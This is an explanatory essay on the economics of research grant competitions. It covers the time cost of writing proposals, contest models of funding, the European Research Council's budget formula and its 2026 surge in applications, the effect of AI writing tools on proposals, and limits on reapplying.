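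Funders use proposals to screen projects, which works as long as a researcher with a strong project can write a convincing proposal more easily than one with a weak project. But the people writing proposals are the people the funder wants to do research, so some research goes undone while they write. There is unusually good evidence on the size of this loss for grants from the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), which funds medical research for the Australian government.

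### The 2012 round

In March 2012 the council received 3,727 proposals for Project Grants, its largest scheme, and later funded 731 of them. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed applicants after the deadline but before anyone knew the results. New proposals took an average of 38 working days of researchers' time and resubmitted ones 28, with an overall average of 34. Preparing all the proposals took about 550 working years, or nine months for every grant awarded. The salaries for that time came to A$66 million, 14 per cent of the A$458 million on offer.

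These figures are based on a few hundred volunteers' estimates of their own time. They leave out the work of referees, panels and administrators, as well as abandoned proposals, so the true total was probably higher.

Applicants who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, found the same among US astronomers and psychologists, whose proposals took 116 hours of the lead investigator's time and 55 hours of the co-investigators'. If a good project makes a proposal easier to write, strong applicants reach a given standard in fewer days, so time spent is a poor measure of a proposal's quality. These findings therefore don't show that applicants could safely spend less time on their proposals.

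Herbert and colleagues also asked researchers with several proposals to rank them. In 174 pairs of proposals from the same researcher, the panels had funded one and rejected the other. The researcher had preferred the funded proposal in 82 pairs and the rejected one in 92. This finding is more troubling for the idea of screening, because either the panels could not tell a researcher's better project from the worse one or the researchers themselves could not, though the data don't show which.

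### Shorter forms and extra stages

The Australian government made shorter applications official policy, and for the 2014 round the council cut its online form from 180 fields to 68. A typical application fell from 100 pages to 50. *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time* (Barnett, Graves and colleagues, 2015) repeated the survey and found that the average proposal took 38 days instead of 34. For the same number of applications, the total time rose from 547 working years to 614.

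Barnett and colleagues suggest several reasons. Researchers may decide how much time to spend based on the reward. The average grant was A$650,000, so a one in five chance of winning was worth A$130,000, which justifies a month or two of work however long the form is. Competition was also getting stronger, and the success rate fell from 23.5 per cent in 2010 to 16.9 per cent in 2013. The council had also kept the scientific plan and the track record, which take most of the time, and its new formatting rules meant everyone had to rewrite their track record.

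The change had some benefits. Applicants spent half as much time logged in to the submission system, some said they had put the time saved into the science, and three quarters preferred the new form. The two surveys reached different self-selected groups, and only 236 people answered the second, so the four extra days may partly reflect who replied. The surveys are less likely to have missed a large saving in time.

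In 2012, two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced their two yearly deadlines for full proposals with a single two-stage contest each year, partly to reduce applicants' workload. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, report that the total workload did not fall meaningfully and that the foundation later abandoned the two-stage system. A short first stage saves time for the applicants it eliminates, but every applicant has to write a first-stage proposal. In New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which also has two stages, these proposals take up three quarters of all the writing time, according to estimates cited by Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*.

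*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a small scheme at the Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation that limited applications to 1,200 words. Each proposal took about seven days, but the grants were small too, with a median of A$60,000 to A$75,000. By the figures in *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, the 228 eligible applications in the scheme's four rounds took about 1,600 days. At the average pay of the NHMRC applicants, that time was worth roughly A$850,000, and the scheme awarded A$1.2 million. Relative to the money awarded, the seven-day proposals cost about five times as much as the 34-day NHMRC ones.

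### What proposals cost now

The newest large study covers four schemes run by two British funders, the Medical Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Pollitt and colleagues surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members in 2022 and 2023, and 11 per cent replied. An average application cost £24,445 in people's time. Applicants bore 89 per cent of that cost, reviewers 7 per cent and panel members 4 per cent. Lead investigators spent a median of 25 days on an application.

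An application cost only 3 per cent of the average sum requested. But the success rate was 23 per cent, so there were more than four applications for every grant, and together they cost 13 per cent of the money awarded. This is close to the Australian figure and to an estimate for the British research councils in 2006. If these funders had supported only 8 per cent of applications, the cost would have been 36 per cent of the money awarded.

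According to NHMRC's *2025 Ideas Grants Factsheet* (2026), the scheme, which funds specific research questions, awarded 190 grants from 2,347 applications. That is a success rate of 8.1 per cent, down from 10.1 per cent a year earlier. If these proposals take as long to write as the Project Grants of 2012 did, applicants together now spend nearly two years writing for each grant awarded. About 860 reviewers also wrote almost 11,500 reviews. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 20 per cent of established investigators who applied for its main type of grant in 2025, down from 27 per cent, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. The agency attributed part of the fall in awards to a new policy of paying for multi-year grants in one lump sum.

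### A model of a proposal competition

Gross and Bergstrom adapt Moldovanu and Sela's all-pay model to this situation. Many researchers each have one project, whose scientific value v only they know. The funder has enough money for a certain share of the projects. It can't see v, so it ranks proposals by their strength x and funds the best. A stronger proposal takes more work to write, but a proposal of a given strength takes less work if the project is better.

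In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, projects are worth between 0.25 and 1. The share worth more than v is (16/9)(1 − v)², which is 44 per cent for v = 0.5 and 11 per cent for v = 0.75. In the time it takes to write a proposal of strength x for a project worth v, the writer could have done research worth x²/v. The writer gets a third of that value back because writing sharpens the idea, and the other two thirds are proposal waste. Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

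Suppose the panel ranks proposals perfectly and the funder can support 45 per cent of researchers. The cut-off is then the value that 45 per cent of projects exceed, which is 0.50. Everyone above the cut-off writes a proposal of the same strength and wins, and everyone below it stays out. The winning strength has to be just high enough that somebody at the cut-off would lose as much by writing as the project is worth. Calling the cut-off v*, that means

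(2/3) × x²/v* = v*, and therefore x² = 1.5 × v*².

If the standard were any lower, people below the cut-off would apply too. A researcher with a better project reaches the same standard more cheaply, and the waste for a project of value v is

(2/3) × 1.5 × v*²/v = v*²/v.

The researcher at the cut-off wastes 0.50 to win a project worth 0.50, and so gains nothing. A researcher with a project worth 0.75 wastes 0.33, and one with a project worth 1 wastes 0.25.

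If the funder can support only 15 per cent, the cut-off rises to 0.71. The researcher with the project worth 0.75 now wastes 0.67 and keeps almost nothing, while the one with the best possible project wastes 0.50. The table gives averages per funded project. In the last column, winning also brings the researcher a private reward worth 0.25, such as prestige or a promotion.

| Share of researchers funded | Value of the weakest funded project | Average value | Average waste | Scientific gain | Gain with private rewards |
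|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 8% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

As money gets scarcer, the funder picks better projects, but the effort wasted on proposals grows faster than the value of the projects. With a single award and many applicants, the net gain vanishes. The winner's proposal has to be strong enough to keep out the next-best researcher, whose project is almost as good, and writing it takes effort worth almost as much as the project. Equal rivals in an all-pay auction likewise compete away the value of the prize.

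The first column includes researchers who decide not to apply, so it differs from the success rate a funder would publish. With perfect judging, everyone who applies wins. Real applicants often lose because panels make mistakes and applicants can't be sure how their project compares with the others.

The model may also explain why the shorter Australian form didn't save any time. Suppose a new form halves the time needed to write a proposal of any given strength. The researcher just below the cut-off would now find it worthwhile to apply, so the standard rises until that person again has nothing to gain, and the waste is unchanged. Time spent can even increase. If dropping the paperwork raises the useful share of the writing from a third to 40 per cent, researchers write for 11 per cent longer, which would turn 34 days into 38, and the waste again stays the same. That fits applicants' comments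 that they had spent more time on the science, though the rise in competition would also explain the extra days.

### How much depends on the best projects being alike

Gross and Bergstrom conclude that proposal competitions are inevitably inefficient when awards are scarce. This conclusion depends on their assumption that project values have a ceiling. The best projects are all near the ceiling and so about equally good, which leaves little reason for putting much effort into separating them. Even the 45 per cent competition does badly in their example, because a funder who picked researchers at random would get projects worth 0.50 on average with no waste.

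Suppose instead that a few projects are worth far more than the rest. Let the share of projects worth more than v be 1/v², so that every project is worth at least 1, a quarter are worth at least 2, and one in a hundred is worth at least 10. The cost of writing is the same and the judging is still perfect. With 45 per cent of projects funded, the average funded project is worth 2.98, the waste is 0.99 and the gain is 1.99, about the same as from picking at random. With 15 per cent funded, the average funded project is worth 5.16, the waste is 1.72 and the gain is 3.44. Scarcer funding now makes the competition more worthwhile, because the best project is well ahead of the next-best and a winner can keep rivals out with a proposal that costs far less than the project is worth.

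*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes a general result by Condorelli about a funder who can find out how much applicants value a grant only by putting them through something burdensome, such as filling in long forms. If the number of applicants falls quickly towards the highest values, as it does whenever values have an upper limit, the funder should impose no burden and not try to tell applicants apart. If it falls slowly, the burden is worthwhile.

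Which case describes research is an empirical question. Carnehl and colleagues note that a small number of scientists produce a very large share of all publications, a pattern Lotka described in 1926. This suggests that values thin out slowly. But a proposal competition can use differences in value only if reviewers can recognise exceptional projects in advance, and the 174 pairs of Australian proposals give little reason to think they can.

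### Poor judges and ambitious applicants

Imperfect judging helps when awards are scarce. Gross and Bergstrom's main calculations assume that panels can spot a weak proposal but have trouble ranking strong ones. Improving an already strong proposal then hardly changes its chances, so the best researchers stop working sooner, much as contestants do in a lottery contest. Under this assumption, the competition benefits science even when there is only one award. A funder that insists its panels are accurate may do harm by leading applicants to put in more work than their real chances justify.

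Noise in judging is less attractive if work on a proposal improves the research. In a model Carnehl and colleagues presented in a talk in May 2024, researchers are identical, and effort e on a proposal makes the research better by e if it goes ahead. Suppose the effort costs e²/2 and the funder can support 20 of 100 researchers. With exact judging, only 20 apply, and each works until the cost equals the private value of a grant. With the ideal amount of noise, all 100 apply and each makes a small effort of 0.2.

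| Private value of a grant | Total benefit, exact judging | Total benefit, noisy judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 22 |
| 4 | 57 | 82 |

The benefits include the researchers' own gains. Exact judging is better when applicants don't have too much at stake, because it leads them to do more useful work. When a grant matters a great deal to researchers, exact judging makes them work so hard that the burden outweighs the improvement in the research.

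Private rewards also turn Gross and Bergstrom's competition into a net loss. Researchers whose promotion depends on a grant will write stronger proposals, but because everyone does so, the same people win as before and all of them have done more work. With perfect judging and a private reward of 0.25, science loses overall when the funder can support fewer than about 23 per cent of researchers, and the funder would then do more for science by dividing the money equally.

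This accounting leaves out the winners' private benefits from the reward. Myers, an economist who extends the model, argues that a planner concerned with everybody's welfare should count them. Doing so would add 0.25 to each figure in the last column of the first table, making them all positive. Leaving out private benefits, as Gross and Bergstrom do, seems better for prestige and promotions, since promoting one researcher often means passing over another.

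Universities also benefit from grants, which usually include overheads to help cover their running costs. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that funders pay overheads separately, perhaps based on an institution's recent research, so that administrators have less reason to judge staff by the grants they bring in. Pollitt and colleagues also think reformers have focused too much on funders' forms. British policy targeted letters of support for removal, but these took only 4 per cent of applicants' time.

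### Whether the writing is wasted

Gross and Bergstrom treat proposal writing mostly as time taken from research. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, tests this with a survey of how US professors expected to spend their time over the next five years. The 2,640 professors in the analysis expected to spend an average of 7 hours a week raising funds, 20 on research and 24 on teaching, administration and other duties.

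Myers found no clear evidence that fundraising took professors' time away from research. Among professors who expected similar amounts of grant money, those who planned 10 per cent more fundraising planned about as much research as the others, and the tiny difference could easily be due to chance. Those who planned 10 per cent more time on other duties planned 2.8 per cent less research.

Energetic professors with good ideas may do more of everything, which could hide research time lost to fundraising. Myers therefore adjusted for dozens of personal and professional characteristics. In a second test, he used only the differences in fundraising that come from how much money an hour of it brings in across a professor's field. Neither changed the result much, but the second test is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss. Some of his simpler calculations, which compare hours instead of percentages,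 show a loss of about six minutes of research per hour of fundraising, much less than the 20 minutes or more lost per hour of other duties.

Better reasons for caution are the survey's low response rate and its reliance on forecasts. Only 3.3 per cent of the professors who received the survey completed it, and those too busy to answer may well be the ones whose research suffers most. Professors who expect to write more proposals may not consider what they will have to cut back on, and people tend to be optimistic about how much research they will get done. Myers points out that forecasts do at least show how professors intend to divide their time over the long run.

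Even if the answers are accurate, professors who spend an extra hour on fundraising without cutting research or other duties must work an hour longer each week. They lose free time in the evenings and on weekends, which matters, but Gross and Bergstrom measure the loss to science.

Myers's own explanation is that much of the writing is research. In a 2018 survey he cites, US scientists said that 38 per cent of the time they spent on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship, close to the third that Gross and Bergstrom assume. If a professor spends an hour less on proposals, they lose 23 minutes of useful work and, on Myers's most pessimistic percentage estimate, do 12 minutes more research. That is a net loss of 11 minutes of useful work, though the professor also avoids 37 minutes of proposal work that doesn't contribute directly to scholarship.

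Pollitt and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether applicants benefit from applying. When given a list of possible benefits, 85 per cent said that applying had helped them find new collaborators, and 80 per cent that it had improved their thinking. But people tend to agree with suggestions on a list, and when asked an open question, nearly half of the 63 who commented said there was no benefit apart from the chance of money. Other activities might also provide the same benefits with less effort.

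### When competition pays

Myers then considers the case where proposal work benefits people other than the writer. Suppose ten equal rivals compete for a grant worth 100 under the lottery rule and together spend 90 on their proposals. If each unit they spend produces 0.5 for the rest of society, the contest results in a net loss of 45 compared with giving the grant away without one. If each unit produces 1.2, the net gain is 18, and it grows as more rivals enter. Competition is therefore better than giving the grant away when proposal work is worth more to others than it costs the writer.

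That is more plausible than it sounds, because scientists capture only a small part of the value of their discoveries. If an hour of research is worth five times what it costs the scientist, and a third of proposal writing is as good as research, an hour of writing is worth 1.7 times its cost. But if the scientist would otherwise have spent that hour on research, society would have gained five times the cost. The argument therefore depends on whether proposals take time from research or from leisure, and Myers's survey is the main evidence that they take it from leisure.

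This also explains why Myers reaches a different conclusion from Gross and Bergstrom, although both models allow for useful writing. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the writer gets the benefit, so making the writing more useful only leads applicants to write more, until the waste is as high as before. In Myers's version, the benefit goes to others, so applicants don't respond to it and all of it is a gain. With the same numbers and large enough benefits to others, the gain per award rises as money gets scarcer. Myers chose the size of those benefits to illustrate the point, and nobody has measured them.

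He concludes that funders should ask for work worth doing even if the application fails, such as a clear research question and a detailed plan. Requiring expensive preliminary results would put poorer laboratories at a disadvantage. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) recommends that funders experiment with ways of allocating money and study the positive effects of proposal writing. The resulting evidence would be a better guide than either model.

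### Paying for work already done

Gross and Bergstrom suggest that funders reward good science once it is complete, so that applicants compete by doing research instead of writing proposals. Applicants would still work hard to win, but the losers' research would also be useful, as on a contest site where the sponsor can use every entry.

Pure prizes have drawbacks that explain why grants exist. Carnehl and colleagues note that prize money arrives too late to buy equipment. A prize also needs a goal that can be defined in advance. The Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 and awarded to Andrew Wiles in 1997, was for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a sponsor could hardly have offered a prize for an unexpected discovery. *Scientific Grant Funding*, an overview by Azoulay and Li, likewise argues that grants are probably the best way to support early, exploratory research.

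A funder can get round both difficulties by paying in advance and choosing people by their past results. Carnehl and colleagues explain how this works with a model by Maurer and Scotchmer. The funder gives everyone a first grant, and later gives grants only to those who used all their earlier ones for research. Suppose a grant brings a researcher 100 in private benefits and doing the research costs the researcher 60. The researcher discounts the future at a rate of 30 per cent per funding period, so 1.30 in the next period is worth 1 today, and an income of 1 in every later period is worth 1/0.3 today. Someone who takes the money and does nothing gets 100 once. Someone who does the work gets 40 now, and another 40 in each later period in which they have an idea worth funding. If that happens with probability λ, working is worthwhile when

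40 + (λ/0.3) × 40 ≥ 100, or λ ≥ 0.45.

Researchers who expect to have a fundable idea at least 45 per cent of the time do the work and keep their funding. The rest take one grant and drop out. The funder learns who is productive without requiring long proposals.

Private rewards such as prestige push applicants in a proposal competition to write ever stronger proposals, but here they can motivate grant-holders to do the work they were funded for. If a grant brought the researcher 160 instead of 100, λ would need to be only 0.18, so more people would do the work to stay in the scheme.

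In the model, the funder gives everyone a first grant, which is impossible for a funder that can support only 8 per cent of applicants. The model also assumes that the funder can see whether a researcher worked. In practice the funder sees publications, and a researcher with none may have been idle or may have tried something difficult that failed. Cutting off everyone without results would push researchers towards safe projects. Carnehl and colleagues cite work by Manso showing that a funder who wants risky research has to tolerate early failures and reward success in the long term.

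Gross and Bergstrom list other dangers. Researchers who already have grants would produce more results and win more grants, newcomers would find it harder to start, and researchers would aim at whatever the funder counts. If the funder counts who published first, races like those in structural biology would also become more intense, and the work would probably be hastier.

Staged grants avoid some of these problems. The funder starts with small sums for many people and gives more to those who make progress, as XPRIZE did with its carbon removal teams. Newcomers can win a first grant without a track record, and the funder bases the larger awards on research it wanted done anyway. But a small first grant may still attract many proposals, and the cost of writing them can quickly approach the value of the grants, as the Australian scheme with the 1,200-word limit shows.

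## The European Research Council: who applies, and how many

The European Research Council (ERC) spends nearly €3 billion a year on basic research. Like Australia's medical research council, it has a fixed total budget however many people apply, but each field's share depends on how many researchers in that field apply.

The ERC runs separate competitions for different career stages. Its Starting Grants offer early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. Panels of researchers judge the proposals, each covering a field such as mathematics or history. According to Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (2023), each panel's share of the budget equals its share of the applications. With 1,000 applications and money for 100 grants, a panel with 200 applications can award 20 and one with 50 can award 5, so every panel funds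 a tenth of its applicants.

The rule guards against inflated scores. Experts tend to want more money for their own field, and panels would inflate their scores if the highest-scoring proposals won regardless of field. The NIH in the United States saw this happen and in 1988 began ranking each application only against others scored by the same panel, with much the same effect as the ERC's formula. The formula also limits political meddling and lets money follow researchers into growing fields. Its weakness is that researchers decide whether to apply partly by how well they expect the panel to judge them.

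### Who thinks it worth applying

In Adda and Ottaviani's model, researchers know how good their own projects are. Applying costs c, and a grant brings a private benefit of v. The panel sees each project's merit with some random error, called judging noise, and funds every proposal that scores above a certain standard. Researchers can't improve their chances by writing more, unlike in Gross and Bergstrom's model, so their only decision is whether to apply. They do so if

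chance of winning ≥ c/v.

If a grant is worth ten times the cost of applying, for example, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Better projects have better chances, so the applicants are the researchers whose projects are above some cut-off. The researcher at the cut-off has a chance of exactly c/v. When more people apply, the panel has to raise the standard, and those near the cut-off drop out.

Suppose a field has money for 20 grants, and researchers apply only if they have at least a 10 per cent chance of winning. If the panel judges perfectly, only the best 20 apply, because everyone else knows they would lose, and all 20 win. If the panel picks winners by pure chance, 200 apply. Between these extremes, more noise in the panel's judgement always brings more applications. Noise makes strong researchers lose more often, so money would be left over if the weakest applicant's chance of winning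 stayed the same. The panel lowers its standard to spend that money, and weaker researchers then find it worthwhile to apply.

A bigger budget also attracts applicants, sometimes so many that the success rate falls. In the model this happens when a few researchers are far ahead of the rest. In 2009 the US Congress gave the NIH an extra $8.97 billion for research grants. The agency spent about a fifth of it on proposals it had narrowly rejected and used the rest for new competitions. So many people entered these that the success rate fell.

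### How perfect judging can empty a field

Now suppose the panel funds a fixed 20 per cent of applications instead of a fixed number. A field has 100 researchers, and the panel ranks them perfectly. If all 100 applied, there would be 20 grants, so the 80 weakest know they cannot win and stay out. That leaves 20 applicants and 4 grants. Now 16 of the 20 know they will lose and also stay out, although all 20 would have won if the number of grants had been fixed at 20. Only four applicants remain, and 20 per cent of four is less than one grant.

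Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation. Researchers stop applying because everyone can tell good projects from bad ones, whereas economists usually worry that a market will break down because buyers can't judge quality.

This is an extreme case, because no real panel judges perfectly and researchers don't know exactly where they rank. But applications in a field can also fall to zero when judging is only fairly accurate. If a few projects are far better than the rest, the model has an equilibrium in which nobody applies, however noisy the judging. A long tail of exceptional projects made a proposal competition worthwhile in the calculations for the Australian grants, but under a fixed success rate it can discourage people from applying.

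The other danger is that money moves to the fields with the noisiest judging. Suppose a council has 24 grants for two fields, each with 20 strong researchers and 80 ordinary ones. Applying is worthwhile if the chance of winning is at least 10 per cent. In the accurate field, the panel always ranks strong researchers above ordinary ones but can't tell the strong ones apart. In the noisy field, the panel can't tell any of the researchers apart.

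In the noisy field all 100 researchers apply, but in the accurate field only the 20 strong ones do. The 120 applicants compete for 24 grants, so the success rate is 20 per cent. At that rate, the noisy field gets 20 grants, of which 4 on average go to strong researchers. The accurate field gets 4, all for strong researchers. Dividing the grants equally between the fields would have funded 14.4 strong researchers on average instead of 8.

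The accurate field could win more money by judging less carefully. Suppose it changed its reviewers so that a strong researcher was only twice as likely to win as an ordinary one. All 100 researchers would then apply, and the field would get 12 grants, eight more than before. On average, four would still go to strong researchers. The noisy field would lose eight grants, and the total number of strong winners across the two fields would fall to 6.4.

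Adda and Ottaviani find the same temptation when they let fields choose how noisy to be. In some of their cases, though, the added noise improves the overall result because it evens out the budgets. They also find that when researchers can choose between fields, weaker researchers tend to choose the noisier field.

### The change of 2014

Until 2014 the ERC gave fixed shares of its money to three domains: about 39 per cent to the life sciences, 44 per cent to physical sciences and engineering, and 17 per cent to the social sciences and humanities. It used the proportional formula only within each domain. From 2015 it applied the formula across all 25 panels. The social sciences and humanities then received about 60 per cent more money, and the life sciences about 20 per cent less.

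To find out whether judging noise explains this, Adda and Ottaviani measured how much reviewers disagree in each field. The ERC's grades were not available, so they used 40,156 grades that reviewers gave to 9,964 proposals at the Research Council of Norway. A language model trained on the titles and abstracts of funded ERC projects sorted the Norwegian proposals into the ERC's panels. Reviewers agreed most in mathematics and astronomy, and least in cultural studies and history.

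Adda and Ottaviani then compared each panel's noise with the average noise of the panels it competed with. They estimate that one standard deviation more noise in a field goes with about 0.4 standard deviations more applications, or nearly 0.6 on some measures of agreement. The field's share of the budget rises by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is about half a percentage point for a typical panel with 4 per cent of the money. Before the reform, noisier panels were not already gaining applications relative to the others.

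This evidence is weaker than it might seem from a test with 25 panels, because the estimate comes from differences in how three domains changed. The calculation treats each panel's own noise as constant, so the reform changed only the average noise of its competitors, and by the same amount for every panel in a domain. The domains also differ in much more than how well reviewers agree. If the social sciences had too little money for the number of people who wanted it, equal success rates would have raised their budget and attracted more applicants even with perfectly consistent reviewers.

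Comparisons within domains are mixed. Molecular biology, where reviewers agreed more than in any other life science, lost budget share, as the theory predicts. But the economics panel's share hardly changed while the sociology panel's grew, even though Norwegian reviewers disagreed more about economics than about sociology and demography.

### Three ways to correct the rule

Adda and Ottaviani suggest making a field's budget less responsive to applications if its judging is accurate. Let r be the share of a field's researchers who apply. For two fields of equal size, the council can divide the money in proportion to r^ρ, choosing a ρ between 0 and 1 for each field. Setting ρ to 1 for both fields gives the ERC's formula, and setting it to 0 for both makes their budgets independent of applications.

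They also suggest putting a noisy field and an accurate one in the same panel, while keeping the same experts for each field. Scores in the accurate field spread out because reviewers can recognise the best projects, so more of its proposals reach the top of the joint ranking. The table applies these rules to the two fields above.

| How the council divides 24 grants | Accurate field | Noisy field | Strong researchers funded |
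|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to applications (ρ = 1 for both) | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| ρ = ½ for the accurate field | 7.4 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
| ρ = 0 for the accurate field | 12 | 12 | 14.4 |
| One joint panel | 20 | 4 | 20.8 |

The joint panel does best in this example, and some evidence suggests that such panels work this way. Basic and clinical researchers often compete in the same panels at the NIH, and Adda and Ottaviani cite a study that found a higher success rate for basic research, where they expect reviewers to agree more.

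But a joint panel for mathematics and history would take money from historians because their reviewers disagree with one another, even if their projects were just as good. Joint panels suit fields that serve the same purpose, such as laboratory and clinical research on one cancer. Researchers in a field with noisy reviews also have good reason to lobby for their own panel, and a council that sets ρ field by field would have to tell some researchers openly that their reviewers are unreliable.

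The last remedy is to rank applications against earlier ones as well, as the NIH does with the same panel's two previous rounds. Suppose 100 people applied in each of those rounds, and only the best 20 apply now. If the top 20 per cent win, 44 of the 220 applications qualify, and about 15 of those are from the current round. If the panel ranked only the current round, 4 of the 20 would win. A panel that judges more accurately than before can gain grants, because more of its proposals get very high scores. This seems the easiest of the three remedies to adopt, since the council wouldn't have to measure noise or merge fields.

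### 7,710 applications

The ERC's panels are now under strain in every field. The call for 2027 Starting Grants closed on 14 October 2026 with 7,710 applications, according to council figures reported in the Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). The previous call drew 4,807, and the one before that 3,928, according to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026).

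The budget also fell, from €705 million to €594 million. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) puts the number of grants at 373, down from 421. The projected success rate is about 4.8 per cent, down from 8.8 per cent a year earlier. Most of the drop comes from the extra applications, since even 421 grants would have meant a success rate of 5.5 per cent. If these proposals take as long to write as the Australian ones did, applicants together spend about three working years on proposals for every grant awarded, up from 1.7 years.

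One cause is that the ERC now lets researchers apply at any time in the first ten years after their doctorate, instead of only from two to seven years after it. The ERC (2026) explained that researchers get the chance to work independently at different stages, depending on their country and discipline. The window is now twice as long, so this change alone would have doubled the number of applications if people were equally likely to apply in every year of it. The increase was probably smaller, because many people can't lead a large project straight after a doctorate.

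Applications were already growing before the window was widened, by 13 per cent in one call and 22 per cent in the next. Another 22 per cent would have added about 1,100 applications this time, but the actual increase was 2,900. If nothing else changed, the wider window added roughly the other 1,800.

The Advanced Grants, for established researchers, are a useful comparison because they had no such change. Their latest call closed seven weeks before the Starting Grant call, and the ERC (2026) reports that applications rose by 3.9 per cent in a year. So anything else pushing up applications had little effect there. The comparison isn't perfect, because Advanced Grant applications had already jumped the year before, and the ERC bars many unsuccessful applicants from reapplying immediately.

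Some of the new Starting Grant applicants may also have moved from the Consolidator Grants, the scheme for the next career stage. Researchers seven to ten years past their doctorate previously had to apply there but can now choose either scheme. The next Consolidator call will help show how many switched.

Applications from outside the European Union also contributed to the rise, though it is hard to say how much. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*, mentions an increase in these applications but gives no number. In the previous round, 21 winners were based outside Europe and planned to move there, up from 11 the year before but still only one winner in twenty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Starting Grants reshape research with €705m for early-career scientists* (2026). Daily Baltic also quotes researchers who blame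 funding cuts in the United States and in European countries, which would lead people who once relied on money at home to apply to the ERC.

### What AI adds

The ERC can't determine how many of the new proposals were written with help from AI tools. Its president, Maria Leptin, said that such tools make writing much faster but may produce a mass of similar, empty text.

Other funders have seen similar growth. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders by the Research on Research Institute. Applications in 2025 were on average 57 per cent higher than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and 142 per cent higher at the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, an EU scheme for early-career researchers. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, say it is not yet possible to tell how much of this is due to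 AI. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but shrinking budgets elsewhere could also have increased applications.

In Adda and Ottaviani's model with a fixed budget, halving the effort of applying doubles the number of applicants if grants are awarded purely by chance, because people will now apply for half the chance of winning, but it makes no difference if judging is perfect, because people below the standard would still be sure to lose. This suggests that AI writing tools should add the most applications in fields where judging is noisy, and under the ERC's formula those fields would then get more money.

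The tools may also make judging noisier. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* finds that the share of proposals for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships scoring below the quality threshold of 70 per cent fell from about 20 per cent to about 5 per cent as language models spread. If almost every proposal looks good, scores bunch together and small chance differences decide who wins. In the model, this gives weaker researchers better odds, so still more of them apply. Some of the improvement may be real, though, because a researcher with a good idea but poor English can now write a clear proposal, which should make judging more accurate.

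Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding*, examined confidential submissions from two large American universities to the NIH and the National Science Foundation, along with the agencies' published awards. Proposals with more signs of AI writing were closer in content to work that the same agency had recently funded. They were also more likely to win funding at the NIH, but not at the National Science Foundation.

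This doesn't prove that the tools make research less original, because people with conventional projects may be more willing to use them. But if the tools steer proposals towards what has won before, funders will find it harder to recognise the unusual projects that justify an expensive competition.

### Limits on applying

The ERC has 91 panels, each of which meets twice a year for a week. Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, wrote that the system worked well with 50 to 150 proposals per panel, but that some panels now receive more than 250. In a 40-hour week, that leaves less than ten minutes for each. The council has added panel members, but a panel that grows too large stops working as a group. The council has also stopped requiring panels to discuss every project in depth. Asking people to wait until their ideas were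 ready had little effect.

In April 2026 it therefore proposed making unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying. A panel grades each proposal A, B or C at the first step, and only those with an A go on to the second. Applicants with a C had to wait two years and those with a B one year, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists push back against stricter European Research Council grant application rules*. The plan added a year to each wait.

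A ban reduces applications by keeping some researchers out and by giving others a reason to wait until their proposals are stronger. Suppose a researcher values a grant at 100 and the effort of applying at 10. Her chance of success is 12 per cent this year and will be 20 per cent next year, when she has better data. Applying now gains her 2 on average, and applying next year would gain her 10. If she can reapply after failing, applying now is worth 10.8 in total, slightly more than the 10 she would gain by waiting. If failure bars her from next year's call, applying now is worth only 2, so she waits. The panel then gets one stronger proposal from her, whereas without the ban it would usually get two.

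But the threat of a ban does little to deter the weakest applicants. Someone whose chance of winning only just justifies the effort of applying, this year and next, expects no net gain from the next attempt and so loses nothing by being banned from it. If judging is noisy, the ban also falls on good researchers who were unlucky.

More than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter against the plan. According to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026), they argued that it would favour "safe" proposals over bold ones and hurt early-career researchers in particular. The first objection is strong, because a bold project is more likely to divide a panel and get a B. The second is weaker for Starting Grants, since missing a few calls matters less to a researcher who has ten years to apply than to one who has five.

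On 29 April the ERC (2026) dropped the longer bans for all schemes except Synergy Grants, which go to small groups of researchers. It kept the wider eligibility windows and a limit of one proposal per researcher in each yearly programme, as UKRO's *The ERC releases its 2027 Work Programme* confirms. So the ERC let more people apply just after giving up its main means of limiting applications. The one-proposal limit stops someone from entering the Starting and Consolidator competitions in the same year, but it doesn't replace the bans, because most of the pressure comes from additional people who each send one proposal.

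The NIH's cap also has no effect on the large majority of applicants, who apply only once or twice a year. Since September 2025 the agency has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher, after finding that one person had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The cap stops people from using AI to send in dozens of proposals and, like curl's limit on open submissions, makes them choose their best ideas.

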